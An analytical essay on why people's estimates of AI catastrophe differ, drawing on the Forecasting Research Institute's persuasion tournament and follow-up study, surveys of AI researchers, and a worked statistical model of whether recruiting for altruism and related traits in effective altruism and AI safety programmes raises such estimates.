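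Suppose that, before hearing any arguments, Ada puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and Ben puts it at 0.1 percent. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten. Ada's odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53 percent. Ben's rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 52.

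Lasting disagreement may come from different starting beliefs, so it does not prove bias. Those beliefs may reflect temperament or experience, such as having seen many predictions of disaster fail.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events up to two years ahead. The experts included published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Some participants probably volunteered through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an EA Forum post that asked applicants about their views on existential risk.

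*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated the other type in mixed groups. FRI offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. For a broader category of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The estimates are dated, since participants gave them before ChatGPT appeared.

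Although the two groups disagreed about probability, when asked to divide an imaginary extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Ties to effective altruism might explain part of the difference in estimates. According to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. If every expert who had attended gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the median among those who hadn't would be at the 29th percentile of all experts, which could be far below 3 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because the two groups' estimates would overlap. Attendance also isn't a psychological trait, and it may reflect earlier worries about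 AI as much as temperament.

The best evidence of a general disposition is that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. An argument about the goals of AI systems gives no reason to expect nuclear war. However, these people may share a belief about how well societies cope with disasters, which evidence could support or undermine.

They may also just use numbers differently, since a person comfortable writing "0.01 percent" can do so for every risk. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

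Experts in other fields also gave higher estimates than superforecasters. The median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the ratio was 7.9. Specialists may know about dangers that generalists overlook, or people who find a danger alarming may be more likely to specialize in it. The second explanation is a selection effect, but the selection could be on beliefs about one danger as easily as on personality.

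One reader proposed a more psychological explanation. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The reader guessed that openness made people accept arguments for AI risk and that neuroticism made the world seem dangerous, and suggested that FRI measure both traits. FRI doesn't appear to have published personality scores for the participants. The data on effective altruists give the guess little support, since openness didn't predict their support for AI safety in 2018, and the men among them were less neurotic than other men.

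It is also unclear how much evidence the participants shared. Several complained that they had argued in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. Critics suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other.

### Eight weeks with the other side

FRI tested that suspicion with a smaller group in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The team recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 participants were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, whom the team expected to give at least a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the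 study, recommended many of them, and others came through the effective altruism community.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

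The table shows the median forecasts. "Existential catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excludes a future in which many people survive under permanent AI control.

| Forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
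| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics said. Among the sceptics, the median estimate rose slightly while the average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. To reach 25 percent by Bayes' rule, the median sceptic would have needed evidence more than 300 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

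FRI's choice of participants made this result more likely. The sceptics it chose had already spent months in a tournament full of arguments about AI and still gave estimates below 1 percent. The concerned participants had presumably heard most of the objections before. A random sample of forecasters might have changed their estimates more.

Small changes in belief are also common when researchers work with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

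Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. At the end of the study, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have listed them. Both groups also expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind, and that killing everyone would be very hard.
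- The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development, and thought that many of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to remove people.

Events before 2030 were unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The most useful question the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their median estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but they gave it a 1 percent chance of happening. Participants also disagreed about how to interpret very rapid economic growth. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and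 four thought it would make no difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, others have often gone extinct as a result, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples.

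That last difference looks like a thinking style, and it may be the most promising psychological explanation for high estimates. It differs from need for cognition, because a person can enjoy complicated arguments and still distrust their conclusions. The sceptics chose to spend 80 hours on a forecasting project, so they are unlikely to dislike hard thinking, even though FRI paid them by the hour. Their distrust may not be a personality trait, because people whose forecasts have been scored for years may have learned it from experience. The study included no measures of personality or thinking style that could distinguish these explanations.

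General gloominess explains the results less well. The sceptics thought serious harm from AI over the next thousand years almost as likely as the concerned group did, but they expected much of it to happen after 2100. Many also regarded their own numbers as alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. People who played down every danger would probably not have answered this way. But with 11 people on each side, the similarity in the long-term forecasts could be partly chance.

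Trust in particular experts may have mattered as much as temperament. FRI asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030. The concerned group said they would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their estimates at all. The two groups had seen the same arguments but disagreed about whose judgment counted as evidence. People who trust different experts can therefore react differently to the same news, even if they score the same on every trait psychologists measure.

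### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. They include three questions about language models' test results and one about the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of these four questions.

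| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (school and professional exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. On all four benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' median year for AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI reached it in 2025.

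This counts against the sceptics' low estimates, which depended partly on the expectation that AI would progress slowly. If AI won't take over from humans until 2450, there is little danger before 2100, but evidence that AI is advancing much faster than expected weakens that argument. That evidence doesn't affect their other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. The sceptics gave their estimates in 2023 and may well have changed their minds since.

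A tendency to expect rapid change could also explain why the experts did better on these AI benchmarks, where high expectations turned out to be right. On climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters but were further from the truth. They predicted that devices would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so one group's temperament can't explain both results, but specialists may generally expect too much of their own field.

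Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the idea that high estimates came from a better reading of evidence in general, which should have made short-term forecasts more accurate, or from a habit of exaggerating, which should have made them less accurate.

They are also a weak test of both. The questions also covered weapons, energy and climate technology, and many were about rare events or things that change slowly. Simply predicting no change did better than the individual forecasters, so a good score may reflect caution more than insight. A person's temperament might also affect only the forecasts that nobody will check for decades.

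Earlier evidence that the sceptics had better judgment about AI was weak. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe, but someone with typical views can predict other people's forecasts fairly well just by assuming that others share those views.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will track experts' predictions of AI progress over time. If the panel also covers extinction, it could show whether the same people raise their estimates as AI improves, which comparisons between groups can't show.

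### Familiarity with the arguments

AI researchers disagree among themselves too. In a large 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests one reason. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and those who knew least about them were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

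Field attributes this mainly to knowledge rather than personality, and thinks unfamiliar experts underrate the danger because they haven't encountered the arguments. The reverse is just as plausible, since researchers who already find AI frightening have more reason to read about AI safety. Colleagues could also influence both familiarity and concern, because someone who works among worried people will pick up their vocabulary and worries.

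FRI's sceptics are a counterexample to the simplest version of Field's explanation, because they learned the arguments well enough to repeat them and still gave estimates near 0.1 percent. Knowledge may raise the estimates of people new to the question but have little effect on people who have considered it and disagree.

The audience at Soares's Harvard talk fits this idea. The event was a 13-minute talk followed by a 35-minute conversation and questions, not a formal debate. Kestin and Soares divided the 89 respondents by how much they had heard about the subject before. (One person had heard nothing.)

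| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less changed their estimates more. Someone who responds only to evidence should behave this way, because an argument gives them new information only the first time they hear it. Those who knew less had also been less sure of their answers, and their confidence rose the most.

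Other explanations are possible. Newcomers may be more inclined to agree with an impressive speaker, or feel more pressure to do so. The expert group's fall came from just two people. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the average change would look too large.

The study also conflicts with Field's on familiarity. Familiarity was unrelated to the audience's estimates before the talk, and afterwards the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the newcomers. Self-selection may explain the difference. An AI expert who knows little about AI safety may have no interest in it, whereas a newcomer who chooses to attend Soares's talk is probably already worried.

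## Whether choosing people for these traits would raise AI catastrophe estimates

Recruiting people for altruism, effectiveness-focus or love of thinking would raise a group's estimates of AI catastrophe only if the recruits score higher on the trait than other people do, and higher scorers give higher estimates than others with the same evidence. Researchers have measured how recruits differ from other people on these traits several times, and the difference is large for expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. Nobody appears to have measured how the traits relate to estimates of an AI catastrophe. The nearest result is the correlation of −0.09 between scores on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale and estimates of extinction from any cause.

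Even without that measurement, we can work out how strong the relationship would have to be to matter.

### From trait scores to an average estimate

Indirect selection can happen without anyone intending it. A coach who picks players for their height ends up with a team that has large feet. Anyone who knows the players' heights and how closely height correlates with shoe size can predict roughly how large their feet are.

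To make the same prediction for catastrophe estimates, suppose that a person's estimate, *y*, depends on their traits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and on everything else that affects it, *e*:

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + *e*

Every quantity here is a distance from the public's average, with *y* and the traits in standard deviations. Each weight, β, is how far the estimate rises when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. If recruiters choose people only for the traits, and the relationship is a straight line, then *e* averages zero among the recruits just as it does in the public. Averaging the equation over the recruits therefore gives

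shift in the average estimate = β₁ × (shift in trait 1) + β₂ × (shift in trait 2),

with one more term for each further trait.

The weights are not simply the correlations, because two related traits share some of their connection with the estimate, and adding the correlations would count that part twice. If the traits correlate with the estimate at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, then

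β₁ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²).

The surveys by Caviola's team supply three of the numbers we need. EAs averaged 1.09 standard deviations above US online workers on expansive altruism and 1.45 above them on effectiveness-focus, and the two scales correlated at 0.23 among the workers. (The standard deviations here are the workers' own, which is why the differences are smaller than the *d* values for the same groups.) The other numbers are assumptions:

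- Each trait correlates with the catastrophe estimate at 0.2.
- A typical member of the public puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent.
- One standard deviation of the estimates is 2 units of log-odds.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It suits this calculation because a piece of evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, whether their starting probability is 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

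With these numbers, each weight is (0.2 − 0.2 × 0.23) / (1 − 0.23²), or 0.163. The average estimate rises by 0.163 × 1.09 + 0.163 × 1.45 = 0.41 standard deviations, or 0.83 units of log-odds. Selecting people on the two traits would therefore raise the typical estimate from 5 percent (log-odds of −2.94) to about 11 percent (log-odds of about −2.1).

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed correlation. The table repeats the calculation for other values of the correlation. Its last column uses applicants to the Dutch introductory course, who had not yet joined the movement.

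| Assumed correlation of each trait with the estimate | Weight | Shift for EAs (standard deviations) | 5% becomes, for EAs | 5% becomes, for Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.163 | 0.41 | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.21 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| −0.1 | −0.081 | −0.21 | 3.4% | 3.8% |

The Dutch column is the better guide to selecting people for these traits, because being part of effective altruism may itself have raised the EAs' scores. However, the applicants' scores may also be too high.

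The assumed spread of 2 units is realistic, and perhaps a little low. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the gap between those two figures implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. Using that value would raise the 11 percent figure to 12 percent.

The formula fails if recruiters also choose people for their views on AI, because *e* then no longer averages zero among the recruits. Selecting for these views can easily have a larger effect than selecting for personality. An organiser who ignored personality and kept only the half of her applicants with the higher catastrophe estimates would raise the average by 0.8 standard deviations, about twice as much as in the main example. The typical estimate would rise from 5 to 21 percent.

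### What recruiters look for

Several programmes have openly selected people for traits like these. In 2020, Yale's effective altruism group received 80 applications for 16 places on its online introductory course. According to *Summer 2020 Virtual Fellowship Retrospective*, the organisers rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on altruism, drive to do as much good as possible, open-mindedness, and excitement about devoting a career or a large part of their income to doing good. To judge open-mindedness, they asked what applicants had recently changed their minds about, and had them argue both sides of something they believed. Apart from open-mindedness, these criteria are close to expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus.

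Bergal and Zabel, who funded student organisers for Open Philanthropy, listed being "truth-seeking and open-minded" among their main criteria and "taking ideas seriously" among the desirable extras. They had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated. They thought organisers had an outsized effect on a group's culture and encouraged them to set high standards for core members too, so a decision about one organiser may affect who else joins.

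*Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023) reports that Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, advertised two of them in Britain for "smart, curious, and ambitiously altruistic" students. The landing pages didn't discuss effective altruism, so many applicants were probably responding to the traits described. Other programmes have emphasised ability more. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme and scholarships for talented high-school students, as part of its work to enlarge the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

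Programmes that train people for AI safety often ask directly about concern over AI risk. Anthropic, the AI company, tells potential applicants to its research fellowship that they may be a good fit if they are "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 percent of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. GovAI, a research organisation in London, comes closer to selecting for a way of thinking. The criteria in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* include strong reasoning, intellectual honesty and comfort in expressing uncertainty, along with a serious interest in a career in AI governance.

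The most detailed figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 AI safety researchers with mentors in each round. It tells applicants that they should know the main models of AI risk and that the programme is for people "committed to AI alignment, security, and responsible governance". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses about 2,200 applications for summer 2026. Applicants had put various AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering. Mentors later ranked the applicants they might want to take, including 15.1 percent of those in the top fifth on this score and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth.

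Judging by the figures for each fifth, the applicants whom mentors ranked averaged about 77 on the score, compared with 69 for the whole pool, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The score measures agreement with the programme about which risks matter, so the mentors' choices favoured people who shared the programme's beliefs. They didn't necessarily favour people with higher catastrophe estimates, because two people can put the risks in the same order and disagree a hundredfold about how likely they are. Mentors may also have been choosing applicants for their knowledge rather than their ordering of the risks, since well-informed applicants probably knew which order was expected.

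MATS (2026) did the analysis to help plan its next round of admissions, and one internal memo argued for selecting more strictly for commitment to AI safety. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors also rate fellows on "mission alignment" during the programme. In a public discussion of whom MATS should admit, a former participant proposed testing applicants, without internet access, on why a system more intelligent than people might be dangerous. Another commenter objected that someone can build useful research tools without believing in existential risk.

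These examples show that recruiters look for the traits, but not that they succeed in selecting for them. A half-hour interview may measure altruism poorly, and a programme that can't measure a trait won't raise its average much among the people it admits. The programmes that matter most to the AI safety workforce also seem to weigh concern, knowledge and technical skill more heavily than altruism. A high average estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe among their fellows would therefore be weak evidence of indirect selection.

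### Four routes from a trait to an estimate

If a survey found that people who score higher on one of these traits give higher estimates, at least four explanations would be possible. They differ in what they imply about whether the estimates are too high.

People who enjoy hard thinking may reason better, so they might follow an argument about AI to the end and notice a danger that others miss. The same ability should help them find the mistake in a bad argument. Better reasoning would therefore raise estimates only if the evidence supports higher ones, and would lower them if the case for catastrophe were weak.

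They may also have come across more of the arguments, since altruistic people look for problems to work on and people who enjoy thinking read long essays about them. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If exposure explains part of that divide, a trait that leads people to read about AI safety could move them from one cluster to the other. This effect would disappear if everyone read the same material, so it can't make the organiser's two groups differ. But what people read isn't a fair sample of the evidence, because a community that worries about AI will look harder for arguments that the risk is high, and share them more widely, than it will for arguments that it is low.

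A third possibility is that values influence beliefs. Someone who finds extinction unbearable may read an ambiguous test of an AI system as a warning, or give a high estimate to express how much is at stake. If their job and status later depend on the danger being real, they have a reason not to lower that estimate. Values could also lower estimates. People who care about future generations may want to believe that humanity will have a future, and the slight negative correlation for the Longtermism Beliefs Scale fits that.

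Finally, the trait may be a marker of a shared social background. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one, which builds its membership and produces knowledge at the same time through channels such as web forums and career advice. If altruistic students at a few universities also share friends and favourite authors, altruism will correlate with high estimates even if it has no effect on them. Recruiting altruistic people from the same universities will still produce a more worried group, but recruiting equally altruistic nurses or aid workers may not.

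To test whether a route to higher estimates is independent of the evidence, we can ask how estimates would change if the evidence pointed the other way. Better reasoners would lower their estimates. Values are the clearest case of independence, because people whose values drive their estimates would change them little. Exposure works through the evidence a person has seen, though that evidence can be one-sided. Social background is partly independent, because friends pass on fashionable opinions as well as sound information.

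A group's average estimate may be right even if recruitment raised it. People who are terrified of floods may be the first to notice that a dam is cracking. The public's average isn't a neutral baseline either, because optimism or unfamiliarity may lower it. Selection can also lower the average of a less worried group. Forecasters who come to think that AI is very dangerous may leave forecasting to work on AI safety, which would make the remaining forecasters look less concerned.

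Selecting people for these traits does change how much we can learn from their agreement. If recruiters chose a hundred people partly for a disposition to give high estimates, their shared alarm is weaker evidence than the same alarm among a hundred people chosen at random. If we knew that values alone had added 0.83 units of log-odds, we could subtract them, and a group average of 20 percent would become about 10 percent. But if better reasoning had added the same amount, subtracting it would make the estimate worse.

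### How plausible the hypothesis is

The hypothesis is worth taking seriously mainly because EAs differ so much from other people on these traits. Given that difference, even a correlation of 0.1 between the traits and AI catastrophe estimates would raise a typical estimate from 5 to 7 percent, and a survey of 200 people would usually fail to detect a correlation that small. The NYU students most sympathetic to effective altruism also found the argument about AI somewhat more plausible than their classmates did. In FRI's tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, so some general disposition may affect all three. Months of exchanging arguments barely brought the forecasters closer together, so their disagreement may stem partly from differences they brought with them.

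The most promising candidate for such a disposition is still the trust in long theoretical arguments that distinguished the concerned forecasters from the sceptics. Bergal and Zabel write that most people working on longtermist projects became interested through philosophical reasoning of the kind common in effective altruism. They add that someone new to the danger from AI would probably find this a strange way to recruit, because it requires people to accept so many steps. A movement that recruits this way may end up with people unusually ready to accept the steps in the case for AI catastrophe. However, none of the trait scales measures this readiness.

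The existing data give the hypothesis little support. The one relevant correlation with a numerical estimate is slightly negative. Personality is only weakly related to cause priorities within the movement. The traits that distinguish EAs are more clearly related to how bad people think extinction would be, and to what they want to work on, than to how likely they think extinction is.

Changes over time are also hard to explain with stable traits. Members' priorities shifted towards AI between 2018 and 2024, although the mix of ages and genders hardly changed and there is no sign that members became much more altruistic. New arguments or the rapid progress of AI explain the shift better. This evidence is about priorities, but the same reasoning applies to members' probability estimates if those rose too.

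Indirect selection on these traits is also too weak to explain the largest disagreements. The concerned participants in FRI's eight-week study began with a median estimate of 25 percent and the sceptics with 0.1 percent, a gap of 5.8 units of log-odds. This gap is seven times the shift in the main example, which already assumed a correlation that nobody has found.

Choosing people for these traits therefore seems more likely to have a modest effect on estimates, in either direction, than a large one, at least for the traits that psychologists have measured. When a community's estimates are much higher than the public's, it makes more sense to look first at whether members joined because they were already worried, and at what they have read. Trust in long arguments could still matter a good deal.

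### How admission distorts correlations

Surveying a movement's members to see whether the more altruistic ones give higher estimates can be a badly misleading test of the hypothesis. Organisers at Yale discovered this with a related question, when they compared admitted applicants' interview scores with how involved they later became in the group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations between −0.23 and 0.10 in four rounds of admissions. The group stopped recommending its selection process and planned to accept everyone above a basic standard.

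A reader replied that the scores might still work well. Among professional basketball players, height has little to do with pay, because short players reach the top league only if they are exceptional in some other way. Teams are still right to choose tall players. The organisers answered that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, which limits the problem. Their samples were too small to show much either way. For spring 2020, the correlation was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.67 to 0.66.

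The basketball example involves collider bias as well as range restriction. Range restriction alone weakens a correlation, but choosing people for two things at once can create a correlation where there was none or reverse the sign of an existing one. It is called collider bias because two causes "collide" in a single outcome, in this case admission.

Suppose a programme adds up each applicant's altruism and concern about AI, both in standard deviations, and admits the top fifth. Anyone admitted with an average score on one trait must have a very high score on the other. If the two traits are unrelated among applicants and both follow bell curves, their correlation among those admitted will be −0.64. If the correlation among applicants is 0.2, it will still be −0.51 among those admitted. Real programmes also select for other qualities, which weakens the effect. With a third, unrelated quality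 that counts equally, a correlation of 0.2 among applicants would become −0.20 among those admitted.

So even if the hypothesis is correct, a survey could find that a movement's most altruistic members are its least worried. This is another reason not to conclude much from the weak links between personality and priorities in surveys of EAs.

Combining members and the public in one sample creates the opposite error. Suppose altruism and catastrophe estimates are unrelated within each group, but members average 1.09 standard deviations higher on altruism and, for some unrelated reason, 1 standard deviation higher on the estimate. A survey with equal numbers from both groups would show a correlation of about 0.2, the value assumed in the main example.

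Researchers can deal with admission effects by using data on everyone who applied, such as MATS's. In the full pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a 65 percent chance of scoring higher on ordering the risks than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't rank. Among 791 applicants to the main research track who had passed the earlier screening, the chance was 61 percent. MATS calls this a substantial weakening and attributes it to range restriction, though the two margins of error overlap. Someone with data from only the last stage would have underestimated how much the whole process favoured people with the expected beliefs.

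### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would begin before people have heard the arguments about AI risk. Researchers would measure the traits, ask people to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date, and record what they had already read and who their friends were. They would also ask about nuclear war and pandemics, to identify people who give high numbers for everything. The sample should include applicants to several programmes and a random group of students from the same universities who didn't apply. Comparing the students with the applicants, and the applicants with those admitted, would show how much the group's traits and estimates change at each step.

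Next, the researchers would follow both the people who were admitted and those who were turned away. A programme changes its participants, so a simple comparison a year later would mix up the effects of choosing people with the effects of teaching them. Yale's organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved in the group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the course. At the London School of Economics, applicants admitted by the effective altruism group were 35 percent more likely than rejected applicants to take part in its other activities. The difference disappeared once the organisers took application scores into account, although they had followed people for only one term.

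Random admission would separate the two effects. In the discussion of Yale's results, a commenter suggested choosing participants by lottery across the whole range of scores. Programmes may be reluctant to turn away their best applicants, but they could limit the lottery to people near the borderline. Leaf made a similar comparison without a lottery. Three months after its 2023 summer programme, it compared the teenagers it had accepted from 755 applicants with those it had narrowly rejected, using statistical adjustments. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* calls the results disappointing, with some evidence of positive changes but less than the cost seemed to justify. The study tested the programme's effect on participants rather than whom it attracted, but it shows that programmes can follow up with rejected applicants.

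The most informative step would be to randomly assign participants to read a strong argument that the risk is high, a strong argument that it is low, or an essay on an unrelated subject. Each of the four routes predicts its own pattern of differences between the reactions of people who score high on a trait and those who score low.

| Route | Estimates before reading | After a strong argument for high risk | After a strong argument for low risk |
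|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Little difference if neither group knows much | Larger rise | Larger fall |
| More exposure | Higher only if they have read more | Similar rise if the argument is new to both | Similar fall |
| Values colouring beliefs | Higher | Larger rise | Smaller fall |
| Shared social background | Higher, but not among people of the same background | Similar rise | Similar fall |

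A fourth group could read a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw. If a trait goes with better reasoning, people with more of it should be harder to convince.

The last step is to score forecasts. Participants would estimate the chances of several dozen AI developments over the next year or two, some alarming and some reassuring. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 30 percent chance scores 0.49, while someone who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81. If altruistic people give alarming events an average chance of 30 percent, others give them 15 percent, and 30 percent of the events happen, then the altruists were better informed about AI, not just gloomier. The researchers still could not be sure that the altruists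 were right about catastrophe, which may depend on questions that short-term forecasts don't cover.

The full study would need about 3,100 people who had read one of two essays to tell whether a trait predicts estimates more strongly after one than after the other, if the two correlations differ by 0.1. Programmes could recruit that many by working together, since MATS alone received about 2,200 applications for one summer and Leaf received 1,563 for its online courses in early 2024. The opening survey would be far cheaper, could run without any programme's help, and would supply the correlation that the worked example had to assume.
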